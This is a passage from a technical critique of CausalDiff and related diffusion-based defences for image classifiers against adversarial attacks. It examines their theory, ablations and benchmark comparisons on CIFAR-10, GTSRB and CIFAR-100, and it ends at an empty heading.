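Random noise is much less harmful because most of it matches neither a nor b and so does not affect the fit. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image has only about one fifty-fifth of its length along any given pattern. If a has length 10 and the patterns are perpendicular, the change would typically move s by about 0.001. The claim that S stays intact therefore holds for random noise but not for attacks aimed at S.

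Against such an attacker, protection depends on how strongly S shows in the image (the length of a) and how distinct its traces are from Z's (the angle between the two patterns). It does not depend on whether S and Z are independent, because the values of s and z can be independent when the patterns are only 10 degrees apart and strongly correlated when they are perpendicular. CausalDiff's loss penalises shared information between the factors, but no term in it directly rewards strong or distinct traces.

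The example does give a good reason to expect some adaptation. Least squares needs no information about the attack, yet its error is limited for any attack that limits the change to the pixels. With perpendicular patterns and an l∞ limit of 8/255, the largest error in s is

(8/255) · (sum of the absolute values in a) / ‖a‖²

If *a* has length 10 and spreads evenly over all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.17. If it spreads evenly over only 300 of them, it is about 0.05. The l2 limit gives 0.05 in both cases. The same defence can therefore withstand both attacks without retuning, though not always equally well.

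Warps are harder to fit into this argument. Even a small warp can produce a large l2 distance, so the formula may allow a large error. Warping a horse's ears also changes exactly what S should record.

### Inferring the factors for each image

A complete least-squares fit has no cleaning strength to choose. CausalDiff, however, takes only ten steps of a fixed size from the encoder's guess.

In the linear example, if a and b are perpendicular and each step removes 10% of the remaining error in s, ten steps leave about 35% of the original error. If the attack makes the encoder return 0 instead of 1 for a horse, the search ends at about 0.65 and the label is right again. If the encoder returns −1, the search ends at about 0.30 and the label is still wrong. The number of steps therefore acts as a cleaning strength, since it determines how large an encoder error the defence can correct.

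How distinct the traces are also matters. Suppose a and b both have length 10 and are 10 degrees apart, and the encoder has made s too low and z too high by the same amount. The two errors almost cancel in the image, so the gradient is small. At the same step size, ten steps would leave more than 98% of the error.

Still, extra steps are less dangerous here than extra noise is for a pixel purifier. In the linear example, they only bring s closer to the least-squares answer, so a defender could continue until the fit stopped improving. This is less safe with a real denoising network, because a long search might find values of s that fit the picture slightly better but are unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

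The starting point also affects the result. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to classify images from unfamiliar settings. It drew several random starting points, kept the one that best explained the image, and improved it step by step. This avoids relying on an encoder whose output the attack may have distorted, although a random start may be much further from the right answer.

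Like latent defences, likelihood maximisation on pixels computes a new gradient for each image, but Chen and colleagues still had to choose how far it could move the pixels. The latent search adds a target specific to each image, because s and z must explain that image.

### Preserving the evidence for the label

Diffusion purifiers change images a great deal. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 images under the l∞ limit, then purified them. A standard diffusion model moved the attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the average l2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical ones, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

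The evidence for the label may still have survived. Much of the movement came from the purifier's own random noise. When Yuezhang and Wei fixed that noise and purified many slightly different versions of an image, the results clustered together, with their typical distance from the centre of the group falling from 1.00 to 0.24. A classifier can benefit from this clustering even if the whole group has moved away from the original.

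They also found that purification mainly shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural and largely keeps changes that resemble natural variation. The least-squares fit similarly discards the part of δ that no combination of a and b can reproduce and keeps the rest. Separating S from Z helps because the classifier can then ignore some of what remains.

How much discarding z helps depends on which factor is easier to change. Suppose a and b are perpendicular, with lengths 10 and 1. An attack of length 0.5 can move s by only 0.05 but z by 0.5, so discarding z helps, because a classifier that also relied on z would be easier to fool. If the lengths are swapped, s is easier to change, and discarding a z that also predicts the label removes the evidence that is hardest to attack.

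Separating S from the label-non-causal features also cannot recover information that the attacker, or CausalDiff's own pixel cleaning, has already erased, such as the faint mark that distinguishes two traffic signs.

### Whether training can recover S and Z

All three reasons assume that the learned s corresponds to the real S. A factor is identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly must recover it, apart from harmless differences such as a change of scale. Zhang and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, write that identifiability can be guaranteed "under mild conditions" for graphs like theirs.

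Without labels, there is no such guarantee. Suppose s and z are independent standard normal variables. Then (s + z)/√2 and (s − z)/√2 are too. A model built on this mixed pair can generate exactly the same images, so we cannot tell from the images which pair is real. I(S;Z) is zero for both pairs, so penalising it cannot select the real one either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while their joint distribution stays the same.

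The theorem applies when nothing restricts how the factors produce the data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit. To see how much such structure helps, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method. Without labels, they found no reliable way to tell which models had separated the factors well.

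They also found that most methods' penalties made the randomly sampled latent factors uncorrelated but left correlations between the factors' average values, which researchers normally use afterwards. CausalDiff could have a similar problem, because its penalty applies to the s and z that the encoder produces in training, but its classifier uses an s found by search at test time.

Labels help because they treat the two factors differently. If the label depends only on s, a model that used the mixed pair would need both of its factors to predict the label, which CausalDiff's graph does not allow. Liu and colleagues used this asymmetry to prove that S can be identified from a single dataset, even if it correlates with Z. By their definition, the learned s must contain nothing from the real Z, although the learned z may still contain some of S. Their main conditions are:

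- The image is a smooth, one-to-one function of s and z, plus noise that is independent of both (Gaussian noise qualifies).
- Different values of s always give different label probabilities.
- Neither factor completely determines the other.
- The model matches the true distribution of images and labels exactly, which assumes unlimited data.

These conditions are restrictive for photographs. Almost every horse in CIFAR-10 has a probability close to 1 of being labelled "horse", so two horses with different ears have nearly the same label probabilities. Also, ten probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in only nine independent ways, so an s that met the second condition could have at most nine dimensions. The second condition matters because it would rule out copying coat colour into s, and CausalDiff's objective allows such copying.

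A diffusion model does not fit the condition on images either. With s and z fixed, changing the random starting noise produces a different picture rather than adding independent noise to the same one. Liu and colleagues exclude two other kinds of image generator, GANs and flow-based models, because these do not follow the additive-noise form.

Real data may only weakly satisfy the condition that neither factor determines the other. If every ship in a dataset is on water, a network cannot learn from the data whether the label refers to the ship or the water. A few ships in dry dock would be enough in theory, but a network trained on a few thousand pictures of ships may learn little from those few.

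Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained networks on handwritten zeros shifted to the left and ones shifted to the right, then tested them on centred digits. An ordinary network scored 42.9% and theirs scored 81.4%. On a benchmark of real photographs from several collections, their method gained only one to two percentage points in two of the tests. They attribute the difference in gains to how much the irrelevant factor varied for each value of the relevant one.

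Another approach uses data from several environments. In an example from Sun, Wu and colleagues, one photographer goes out on sunny mornings and mostly finds dogs on grass, while another goes out on snowy evenings and mostly finds cats in snow. If the link between animal and background differs enough between environments, a model can learn which relationships stay the same. Their theorem requires enough environments that are sufficiently different, which they name as a possible drawback.

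They tested the idea on artificial data with known factors, measuring how well the learned factors correlated with the true ones. With five labelled environments, the average correlation was 0.84 for S and 0.71 for Z. When they pooled the data and removed the environment labels, the averages fell to 0.71 for S and 0.41 for Z. The pooled result is more relevant to CausalDiff, which trains on a single pooled dataset.

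Later work has relaxed other conditions but still uses several domains (datasets that differ in style or source). In *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, Shrestha and Fu (2024) proved that content and style can be identified without assuming that all the latent variables are independent or knowing how many there are. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) tries to remove further assumptions, again for data labelled by domain. It states that content and style may become arbitrarily entangled without matched samples across domains.

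In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide disentanglement into two properties. A learned s is consistent if the real S stays the same whenever s does, and restricted if changing s changes nothing except the real S. Labels that give only the value of S guarantee that s is consistent but not that it is restricted, so changing s could still change a horse's coat colour. Class labels give even less information about S, because "horse" does not specify the shape of the ears. In their framework, s is restricted exactly when z is consistent, so the missing supervision would have to concern Z. For example, a defender could collect pairs of pictures that show different animals against the same background.

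Even perfect identification would not make a classifier robust. In the linear example, a defence that knows a and b exactly still fails when a has length 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on prediction error when s and z combine in new ways, such as a desk in a bedroom. The limit depends on how quickly the inferred factors can change as the image changes, a rate that corresponds to 1/(‖a‖ · sin θ) in the linear example. The theorem assumes only that this rate is finite, but it must also be small for the classifier to be robust. The theorem also assumes that factors always produce images in the same way, whereas an attacker alters the image after it has been produced.

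### The bound on purification risk

The argument for CLIPure does not depend on identifying S. Zhang, Bi and colleagues model an attack as a gradual process in which an input x drifts towards a higher classification loss L and also receives random noise:

dx = α · sign(∇L) dt + σ dw

Here α is the strength of the attack, σ is the strength of the noise and dw is a small random step. Purification runs time backwards from the attacked input, with an added term that favours inputs with a high probability p(x) among clean data:

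dx = [α · sign(∇L) − σ² · ∇log p(x)] dt + σ dw̃

They define purification risk as the KL divergence between the paths that purification takes and the paths that the attack takes. Ignoring everything between the two ends of the paths cannot increase this divergence, so comparing only the ends gives a lower bound. They derive

risk ≥ ½ · average of ‖∇log p(x_adv)‖² · σ²Δt − KL(p_adv ‖ p_clean)

where x_adv is an attacked input, Δt is a short time, and p_adv and p_clean are the distributions of attacked and clean inputs. They conclude that purification should work better in a space where the probability changes smoothly and attacked inputs differ clearly from clean ones.

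The derivation contains a sign error. It splits the logarithm of a product into two parts but subtracts the second instead of adding it. With the sign corrected, a larger difference between attacked and clean inputs would raise the bound instead of lowering it. The published bound can also be negative, and a negative bound is uninformative because a KL divergence is never below zero. For example, if the first term is 1 and the divergence is 5, the bound is −4.

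The first term, which comes from comparing two normal distributions, also has a problem. The distributions' means differ because of both the attack's own drift and the gradient of log p, but Zhang, Bi and colleagues keep only the gradient.

A more direct calculation avoids the disputed term. Purification starts from the same distribution of attacked inputs that the attack produces, so the two processes agree at that end. The divergence between the ends is therefore exactly

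average over x_adv of KL( purified input given x_adv ‖ original input given x_adv )

A purifier has low risk if it returns the clean inputs that an attacked input probably came from. This is a sensible goal, but the formula has no separate term that rewards a large difference between attacked and clean inputs.

The model also describes ordinary PGD poorly. PGD adds no random noise at each step, so σ = 0 and the likelihood term disappears from the backward equation. Undoing the attack then means only reversing its gradient steps, which a defender cannot do exactly without knowing the true label and the attacker's steps.

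To guarantee low risk, Zhang, Bi and colleagues would need an upper bound. Even a correct lower bound would not show that a defence works, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with a risk of zero or of 1,000. The right-hand side of the published bound also does not depend on the purified output, so it has the same value whether or not the purifier restores the right class.

How well purification works also depends on the encoder, not only on smoothness in the latent space. The attacker's limit is on pixel changes, and the encoder determines how far a small pixel change moves the embedding. If the encoder turns a pixel change of length 0.5 into an embedding change of length 10, the purifier has a much larger error to correct, however smooth the distribution of embeddings is.

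### Likelihood gaps on undefended CLIP

Zhang, Bi and colleagues support their choice of space with measurements. They attacked 512 ImageNet images with AutoAttack and estimated the likelihoods of the clean and attacked versions in four ways. The estimates from a diffusion model on pixels barely differed between the two groups. Those from a model of Stable Diffusion's image-only latent space differed more, and the two CLIPure estimates differed most, with KL divergences several orders of magnitude larger than in pixel space.

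These figures measure how well each likelihood estimate separates the two groups, not the true divergence between them. An embedding is computed from the pixels, and such processing can never increase the KL divergence between two groups, so the true divergence must be at least as large in pixel space as in CLIP's space. The figures are still relevant because a purifier follows its estimate rather than the true probability, but they do not show that one space is inherently better.

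The choice of attack also favours CLIP. AutoAttack targeted the undefended CLIP classifier, so it searched for changes that would disturb CLIP's embeddings, and the disturbance unsurprisingly showed up most clearly there. Its objective did not include keeping the embeddings likely, because the classifier did not measure their likelihood.

An adaptive attacker has a reason to look for an image that CLIP misclassifies but whose embedding is as likely as that of a typical clean image. For CLIPure-Cos, the likelihood is the embedding's similarity to "a photo of a". Keeping that similarity constant rules out only one of the embedding's several hundred directions, so the attacker can still use many others. CLIPure-Diff estimates likelihood in a more complicated way, but an attacker who knows the model can include that estimate in the attack too. The gap in likelihood between clean and adversarial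 images could then shrink or disappear, and the purifier would have little to correct.

Yuezhang and Wei give another reason not to rely on differences between distributions. They compared purified and clean images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in the features computed by a standard network. Purification reduced this distance, but a smaller distance did not consistently mean higher robustness across methods and noise levels. Distance in a semantic space did not explain robustness either.

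A better predictor of robustness was how strongly the purifier compressed small differences between inputs when its randomness was fixed. More compression went with more robustness. For CausalDiff, the equivalent would be to measure how far an attacker can move the final s within the allowed change to the image.

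## Controlled experiments on what the separation contributes

Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment relevant to whether separating S from Z helps. In one, they compared four models on artificial data whose true factors they knew. In the other, they removed parts of CausalDiff and attacked the remaining model.

### The toy study

The artificial data consist of 2,000 points that follow CausalDiff's causal graph:

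1. Draw s, eight numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1, and z, eight numbers from one with mean 1 and variance 1.
2. Multiply these 16 numbers by a random matrix to get the data point x.
3. Multiply s by eight random weights to get a score. Points that score above the median get the label 1, and the others get 0.

The discriminative model is a small network that predicts the label directly from x. The generative model picks the label that makes x most probable. The third model is causal but has no separation, so a single latent vector v accounts for both x and the label. The fourth is also causal, but it has separate latent vectors s and z and predicts the label from s alone. At test time, both causal models infer their latent vectors from x and classify from those.

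Zhang and colleagues attacked all four models with 100-step PGD at increasing l∞ limits. The discriminative model had the highest clean accuracy but fell to 0% by a limit of 1.2. The generative model had the lowest clean accuracy but lost little of it. At a limit of 6.4, the causal model without separation kept 61.4% accuracy and the one with separation kept 71.8%, though the latter was slightly less accurate on clean points.

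Most of the improvement over the discriminative model came from something the two causal models share, and separation added about ten percentage points. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because the data are split evenly between two labels and a model that always predicted the same label would keep 50% accuracy under any attack.

Two further measurements compare how the models respond to an attack. The latent shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the latent vectors of a clean point and its attacked copy, so it is zero if the attack doesn't change the vector's direction. The margin is the smallest change PGD could make to flip a correct label.

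| Model | Latent shift | Fall in probability of the true label | Margin, l2 | Margin, l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 1.15 | 0.81 | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| Generative | 0.06 | 0.27 | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| Causal, no separation | 0.29 | 0.32 | 9.58 | 5.30 |
| Causal, with separation | 0.27 | 0.22 | 10.64 | 6.28 |

Separation hardly changed the latent shift. A small shift is also poor evidence of robustness, since the generative model had by far the smallest shift but also the smallest margins. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the generative model's latent vector barely distinguishes the classes. For the separated model, they report the shift of s but not of z, so the table doesn't show whether the attack mainly changed z.

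The margins seem too large. Suppose the random weights are standard normal values (the paper specifies only that they are random). The average point's score is then 0.8 standard deviations from the median. Moving s by 0.8 in the right direction takes the score to the median and changes each number in x by 0.8 times a standard normal value. If x has 16 to 64 numbers, the largest of these changes is typically about 2. A larger change in the same direction would change the point's true label, so an accurate classifier can't have an average l∞ margin much above 2. The separated model's margin is three times that. Either the data are on a larger scale than I have supposed, or PGD missed smaller changes that would have flipped the model's prediction.

 

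The data also fit the separated model's assumptions exactly. s and z are independent and z has no effect on the label, so nothing in z correlates with the label as water does with ships. The study therefore tests whether the model works when its graph is right. It can't test whether the model recovers all of S, because the label depends on only one weighted sum of the eight numbers in s. The other seven independent combinations affect x but not the label, just as z does, so no model could distinguish them from z.

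Zhang and colleagues report a single set of results. Repeating the study with new random matrices would have taken little extra work and shown how much the ten-point gain varies.

### Removing parts of CausalDiff

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested CausalDiff with and without its main parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks at the l∞ limit of 8/255 and the l2 limit of 0.5 use AutoAttack. Dashes mark combinations they did not report.

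| System | Clean | l∞ | l2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |
| Pixel cleaning, then a standard classifier | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
| Latent search without pixel cleaning | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |
| The same, trained without the separation term | – | 65.04 | – | – |
| Encoder's s, with no search or cleaning | 91.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

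Pixel cleaning helps mainly against l∞ attacks. Adding it to the latent search raised accuracy by 13.87 points under l∞ attacks and 1.37 points under l2 attacks, but lowered it by 1.37 points under StAdv.

The latent stages raised accuracy under l∞ attack by 8.40 points compared with pixel cleaning and a standard classifier. But they also raised clean accuracy by 7.03 points, so most of the gain was present without any attack, possibly because the standard classifier performs poorly on cleaned images. The l∞ attack lowered the full system's accuracy by 7.22 points and the pixel-cleaning system's by 8.59, a difference of only seven of the 512 test images. The difference was larger under l2 attacks, which lowered accuracy by 3.90 and 7.61 points respectively.

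The separation term is the CLUB penalty on information shared by s and z. Without it, the latent search classified 333 attacked images correctly instead of 354. If the counts came from two separate random samples of 512 images each, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly −1.6 to 9.8 points, which includes zero.

Both systems were presumably tested on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison based on the images that only one system classified correctly. A net difference of 21 is significant at the 5% level if there were fewer than about 115 such images, but the paper doesn't give the number. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, and Zhang and colleagues give no error bars, citing the computation needed to run the attacks.

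Several positive weights for the penalty were tested, and all gave better clean and robust accuracy than a weight of zero, which makes a chance result less likely. However, every comparison uses the same zero-weight model, so one unlucky training run for that model would make all the other weights look good. The 69.14% is also the best result from the series. Weights larger than those reported made the diffusion model collapse, so there was little room to test stronger separation.

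Even a reliable four-point gain would measure only the effect of the extra penalty. With the penalty's weight set to zero, the system still has two latent vectors, classifies from s alone, and trains with the KL term, which also discourages dependence between the vectors. The toy study included a model with a single latent vector, but the CIFAR-10 tests did not. Testing a version of CausalDiff that runs the same search on a single vector would measure much more directly what the division contributes.

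### The encoder alone

The system in the last row of the table uses the trained encoder and classifier, so its s comes from the same training with the same separation penalty. It labels 91.99% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones, under either limit. A separated representation therefore gave no protection by itself at these limits. Small changes to the pixels were enough to make the encoder return the wrong s, so the attacker didn't need to alter anything the classifier ignores.

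If Zhang and colleagues are right that the encoder models the region around each image imprecisely, then the network learned which features determine the label without learning to measure them reliably.

Adding ten steps of search over s and z raised l∞ accuracy from zero to 69.14%, with only four fewer clean images classified correctly. The 21-image difference is some evidence that separation helps the search, but nearly all of the measured robustness appeared only when the system optimised its factors at test time.

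A score of zero also doesn't measure how small a perturbation is enough to make the encoder fail. Attacks with much smaller limits, such as 1/255, could show whether its s is at least harder to change than the features of an ordinary classifier.

### Why the search might help

One explanation is that the search finds better factors, because it corrects guesses from the encoder that don't fit the picture.

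The other explanation is that the search makes the attack harder to compute, which would be gradient masking. Each step changes s by a gradient g, multiplied by a learning rate r:

new s = s − r · g(x, s)

To attack this step, the attacker needs to know how the new s responds to a change in the image x:

change in new s = (1 − r · ∂g/∂s) · (change in s) − r · (∂g/∂x) · (change in x)

Since g is already a gradient, ∂g/∂s and ∂g/∂x are second-order gradients, and attack code can easily omit them by treating g as a constant. The attack then accounts only for the encoder's own response to the image. If the missing terms are small, the search barely changes how s responds, and attacking it should be about as easy as attacking the encoder. If they are large, an attack that omits them follows the wrong gradient. Zhang and colleagues state that their attacks backpropagate through the whole system,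 but not whether this includes the second-order terms.

There is evidence that attacks with complete gradients defeat some defences of this general kind but not others. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, re-tested CLIPure on CIFAR-10 with the second-order gradients restored. Robust accuracy fell from 91.1% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Cos and from 88.0% to 0.0% for CLIPure-Diff. They also ran AutoAttack on four purifiers that optimise the image's pixels, differentiating through the entire optimisation. These purifiers kept between 71.09% and 87.50% accuracy on 128 images. They conclude that optimising at test time is not inherently ineffective, but that a defence's robustness must be demonstrated against attacks with complete gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) likewise warns that, without exact gradients, a high score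 may reflect the limits of the test.

Neither paper settles the question for CausalDiff, which Wesego and Rooshenas did not test. But the four purifiers weaken the case for separation even if the first explanation is right. They have no S or Z and pass the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier, so a defence can apparently gain a lot from test-time optimisation without separating anything.

A simple experiment would help distinguish the two explanations. AutoAttack found a successful attack on the encoder for every test image that the encoder had classified correctly. Zhang and colleagues could run the system with the search on those attacked images. If it mislabelled most of them, the 69.14% would have to be an overestimate, because AutoAttack would have missed attacks within the limit that beat the system. If it classified most of them correctly, the search would be correcting the encoder's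 errors on those images, although a better attack might still find other altered images that the system mislabels.

### Plots and generated images

As evidence that training separated the factors, Zhang and colleagues plotted s and z for 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images using t-SNE, which maps vectors to two dimensions and tends to keep nearby points close together. The s vectors formed a cluster for each class, with blurred boundaries only between dogs, cats and birds. Aeroplanes lay near birds, and trucks near cars. The z vectors showed no visible relation to the classes. Plotting both vectors together gave clusters with blurrier edges than s alone.

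The clusters in s are unsurprising, because s is trained to predict the label and the plot includes only images that the system classified correctly. The features of an ordinary classifier, which has no robustness, would probably form similar clusters.

The plot of z matters more because it is meant to show that z contains no label information, but t-SNE is poorly suited to showing this. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) gives an example in which t-SNE turns data with two obvious clusters and one badly placed extra point into a shapeless blob. Label information can also be present without forming clusters. If most of the numbers in z describe the background and one identifies the animal, images with similar backgrounds will be neighbours and the classes will look mixed, yet a classifier could predict the label from that one number.

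The size of the gaps in a t-SNE plot is unreliable too. Bergam and colleagues show that adding the same constant to every squared distance between points doesn't change which plots t-SNE can produce. Squared distances of 1 within clusters and 4 between them can therefore give the same plot as 101 and 104, where the clusters are barely separated. This affects the toy study, where Zhang and colleagues also used t-SNE plots to argue that the separated model has the widest gap between classes.

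The match between images generated from s for clean and attacked pictures is weak evidence because Zhang and colleagues cleaned the attacked picture's pixels before inferring s, and the cleaning may have caused the match.

### Measuring separation directly

A direct test would measure how far s and z move under attack, relative to how much each normally varies between clean images. If z absorbs the attack, it should move further than s. Comparing the encoder's s and the final s with the clean image's s would show whether the search moves s back towards its clean value. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, since a defence can resist noise and still fail against an attack aimed at s.

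To test whether z contains label information, one could train a new classifier to predict the label from z alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy well above 10% would mean that the separation is incomplete. CausalDiff's objective also doesn't stop background information from entering s. To check for this, one could train a network to predict the background colour from s and test it on images without the usual link between background and class.

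Before CausalDiff existed, Ness and colleagues measured separation in deep CAMA, CaaM, CausalAdv and DICE. Their separation score is 1 minus the distance correlation between the two vectors. Distance correlation compares the distances between pairs of images in one vector with the distances between the same pairs in the other, and is zero only if the vectors are independent. Averaged over three datasets, the scores were 0.917 for deep CAMA, 0.819 for CausalAdv, 0.424 for DICE and 0.132 for CaaM, so designing a model to separate factors doesn't ensure that it does.

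Models with higher separation scores lost fewer percentage points of accuracy under attack (correlation −0.820, p = 0.001). This is the best quantitative evidence that separation and robustness go together, but it comes from only 12 trained models (four designs on three datasets). CausalAdv and DICE also trained on attacked images. Deep CAMA's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 15.2%, so it could lose at most 15.2 points there. The correlation between separation and accuracy under attack was much weaker, at 0.429, and not statistically significant. In one DICE training run, separation eventually rose while accuracy under PGD fell.

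A model can also get a high separation score without separating anything. If z were pure noise, it would be independent of s and the score would be close to perfect. CausalAdv came close to this, since its style vector was almost useless for reconstructing the image. A test of CausalDiff would therefore need to check both that z is independent of s and that z describes the image.

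## Benchmark results on unseen attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared CausalDiff with 13 other defences on CIFAR-10. They ran AutoAttack under the l∞ limit, AutoAttack under the l2 limit, and StAdv, which warps the image. They averaged the three robust accuracies to measure robustness to unseen attacks. The table gives the main results as percentages. DDPM and EDM are two designs of diffusion model, and EDM is the stronger one. In the last two rows, the diffusion model only supplied extra training images.

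| Defence | Clean | l∞ | l2 | StAdv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalDiff (DDPM) | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 | 86.39 |
| Diffusion classifier with cleaning (EDM) | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 | 82.38 |
| Likelihood maximisation (EDM) | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 | 78.06 |
| Likelihood maximisation (DDPM) | 80.47 | 53.32 | 63.09 | 74.22 | 63.54 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 | 47.20 |
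| Adversarial training on l∞ (EDM) | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 | 47.85 |
| Adversarial training on l2 (EDM) | 95.90 | 53.32 | 84.77 | 5.08 | 47.72 |

CausalDiff had the highest score on every attack. Under l2 attacks, it classified eight more of the 512 test images correctly than even the network trained against those attacks.

Its lead over the diffusion classifier comes mostly from the l∞ attack. If the two scores came from separate random samples of 512 images, the 95% interval for the difference would be 2.4 to 12.3 percentage points on l∞ and −0.2 to 8.8 on l2, which just includes zero. On StAdv, the two defences differ by only two images.

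The l∞ attack was also not entirely unseen, because Zhang and colleagues used the separation-penalty weight that scored best under it. They also compared clean and attacked images to support their choice of noise levels for the pixel stage.

An average of three scores measures robustness to an attacker who picks one of the attacks at random. A real attacker could try all three on each image and keep whichever worked. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for this, but their figures give a range for it. If an image mislabelled without an attack counts as an error under every attack, the three attacks caused new errors on at most 7.22 + 3.90 + 0.39 = 11.51% of images, so CausalDiff's combined score must lie between 78.72% and 83.01%. The same calculation gives 67.45% to 75.67% for the diffusion classifier. If the individual scores are right, CausalDiff therefore has the higher combined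 score, however often the attacks succeed on the same images.

### Which defences withstand StAdv

StAdv reduced the accuracy of both adversarially trained networks in the table to about 5% or less. CausalDiff, the diffusion classifier and likelihood maximisation with EDM each classified only two fewer of the 512 images correctly than they did without an attack. Likelihood maximisation with EDM cleans pixels and doesn't separate any features, so robustness to this unseen attack is not unique to latent separation.

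The strength of the diffusion model made a larger difference. StAdv made likelihood maximisation with DDPM misclassify 32 images, and the method's average over the three attacks was 14.5 points lower with DDPM than with EDM. CausalDiff achieved its scores with the weaker design, which is one point in its favour. Zhang and colleagues expect it to do better with EDM, but they did not test this.

DiffPure's results show that cleaning pixels alone is not enough. The method scored 12.89% on StAdv, although it did better than likelihood maximisation with EDM on l2 attacks. This fits the earlier finding that StAdv needed more noise than the other two attacks did.

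Robustness varied both among defences that train on attacks and among generative models. DICE trains on attacked images but still scored 82.46% on StAdv, close to its 82.85% on clean images. Its average of 53.85% was the highest among the defences that train on attacks. A generative classifier based on an earlier kind of diffusion model had 95.04% clean accuracy but 0% under all three attacks. Deep CAMA, which also separates causes, averaged 12.15%.

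The range of attacks is also narrow. Two of the three tests use AutoAttack to change pixel values and differ only in how they measure the change. Zhang and colleagues did not test CausalDiff on CIFAR-10 against l1 attacks or against changes larger than the usual limits.

### Traffic signs

On GTSRB, CausalDiff had 97.85% clean accuracy. It scored 80.86% under both the l∞ and l2 attacks and 86.13% on images with artificial fog, for an average of 82.62%. The best alternative, an adversarially trained network, had 92.58% clean accuracy and scored 74.78%, 80.47% and 78.13% on the same three tests, for an average of 77.69%.

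The average includes fog, which is not an adversarial attack because nobody chooses it to fool a particular classifier. Excluding fog reduces CausalDiff's lead in the average from 4.93 to about 3.2 points. The two defences perform almost equally on l2 attacks, where CausalDiff lost more accuracy relative to clean images (16.99 points, compared with 12.11). CausalDiff also lost more than twice as many points to the l∞ attack on traffic signs as on CIFAR-10, despite higher clean accuracy on the signs.

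The GTSRB comparison includes no diffusion purifier or diffusion classifier, so it cannot show whether separating latent factors works better than cleaning pixels. It also leaves out StAdv, the attack on which adversarial training did worst. The fog result still suggests that CausalDiff copes with at least one natural change it was not designed for.

### CIFAR-100

For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues report only the l∞ attack, so the results provide little evidence of how well the defenses adapt to different attacks. CausalDiff scored 56.25%, ahead of the diffusion classifier with cleaning (53.12%), the best adversarially trained network (42.67%) and DiffPure (7.81%).

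But CausalDiff labelled only 65.62% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.47% for the diffusion classifier. If an attacker altered a fraction p of all images, the expected accuracies would be

CausalDiff: 65.62 − 9.37p

Diffusion classifier: 80.47 − 27.35p

CausalDiff is the better choice only when p, the fraction of images that have been attacked, is above about 0.83. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low clean accuracy to the weaker diffusion model and to having too few training images to learn S and Z.

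The three-point lead in robust accuracy is also uncertain. On CIFAR-100, every score for CausalDiff and the diffusion-based defences is a multiple of 1/128, which would be very unlikely if the test used 512 images. If it used 128, the lead is four images. Even with 512, the lead would be about one standard error.

### How comparable the baselines are

Zhang and colleagues compare scores obtained under different conditions. Their CIFAR-10 scores for the diffusion classifier and for the l∞-trained network with EDM are identical to Chen and colleagues' published scores. The CIFAR-100 scores for adversarial training match those on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the standard test set, whereas the diffusion-based scores come from a small sample. Reusing published scores is common when tests require a lot of computation, but the gaps between defences then partly reflect differences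 in test images and attack code.

In the CausalDiff paper's comparison, the two versions of CausalAdv, an earlier causal defence, scored 24.36% and 8.76% under l∞ AutoAttack. The original CausalAdv paper reported 51.56% and 54.09%. The CausalDiff paper does not discuss the gap, so its results are a poor basis for ranking the two defences, although even the higher CausalAdv figures are well below CausalDiff's 83.01%.

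The choice of attack can change a score by even more. In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues used BPDA with EOT. CausalDiff scored 88.48% and DiffPure scored 81.40%, up from DiffPure's 53.12% under AutoAttack at the same l∞ limit. The diffusion classifier is listed at 75.67% in both comparisons, so DiffPure is ahead of it under BPDA with EOT but far behind it under AutoAttack.

DiffPure's scores also vary across later tests. Wesego and Rooshenas list it at 51.25% or 57.03% under PGD with EOT, depending on the classifier. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report 42.20% for DiffPure under 200 steps of PGD that averaged 20 random draws at each step. Their own best purifier scored 62.13% under that attack and 75.83% under AutoAttack, with the same limit and classifier. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak*, blame inaccurate gradients and improper test protocols for much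 of the robustness attributed to diffusion purifiers. A difference of several points between scores from different protocols is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

The comparison with pixel purifiers is also incomplete. CausalDiff's pixel stage, followed by a standard classifier, averaged 77.48% on CIFAR-10, about 14 points more than ordinary likelihood maximisation with DDPM. Zhang and colleagues did not try EDM with the same restriction to low noise levels, so they did not compare CausalDiff with the pixel purifier that their own results suggest would be strongest.

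### Running time

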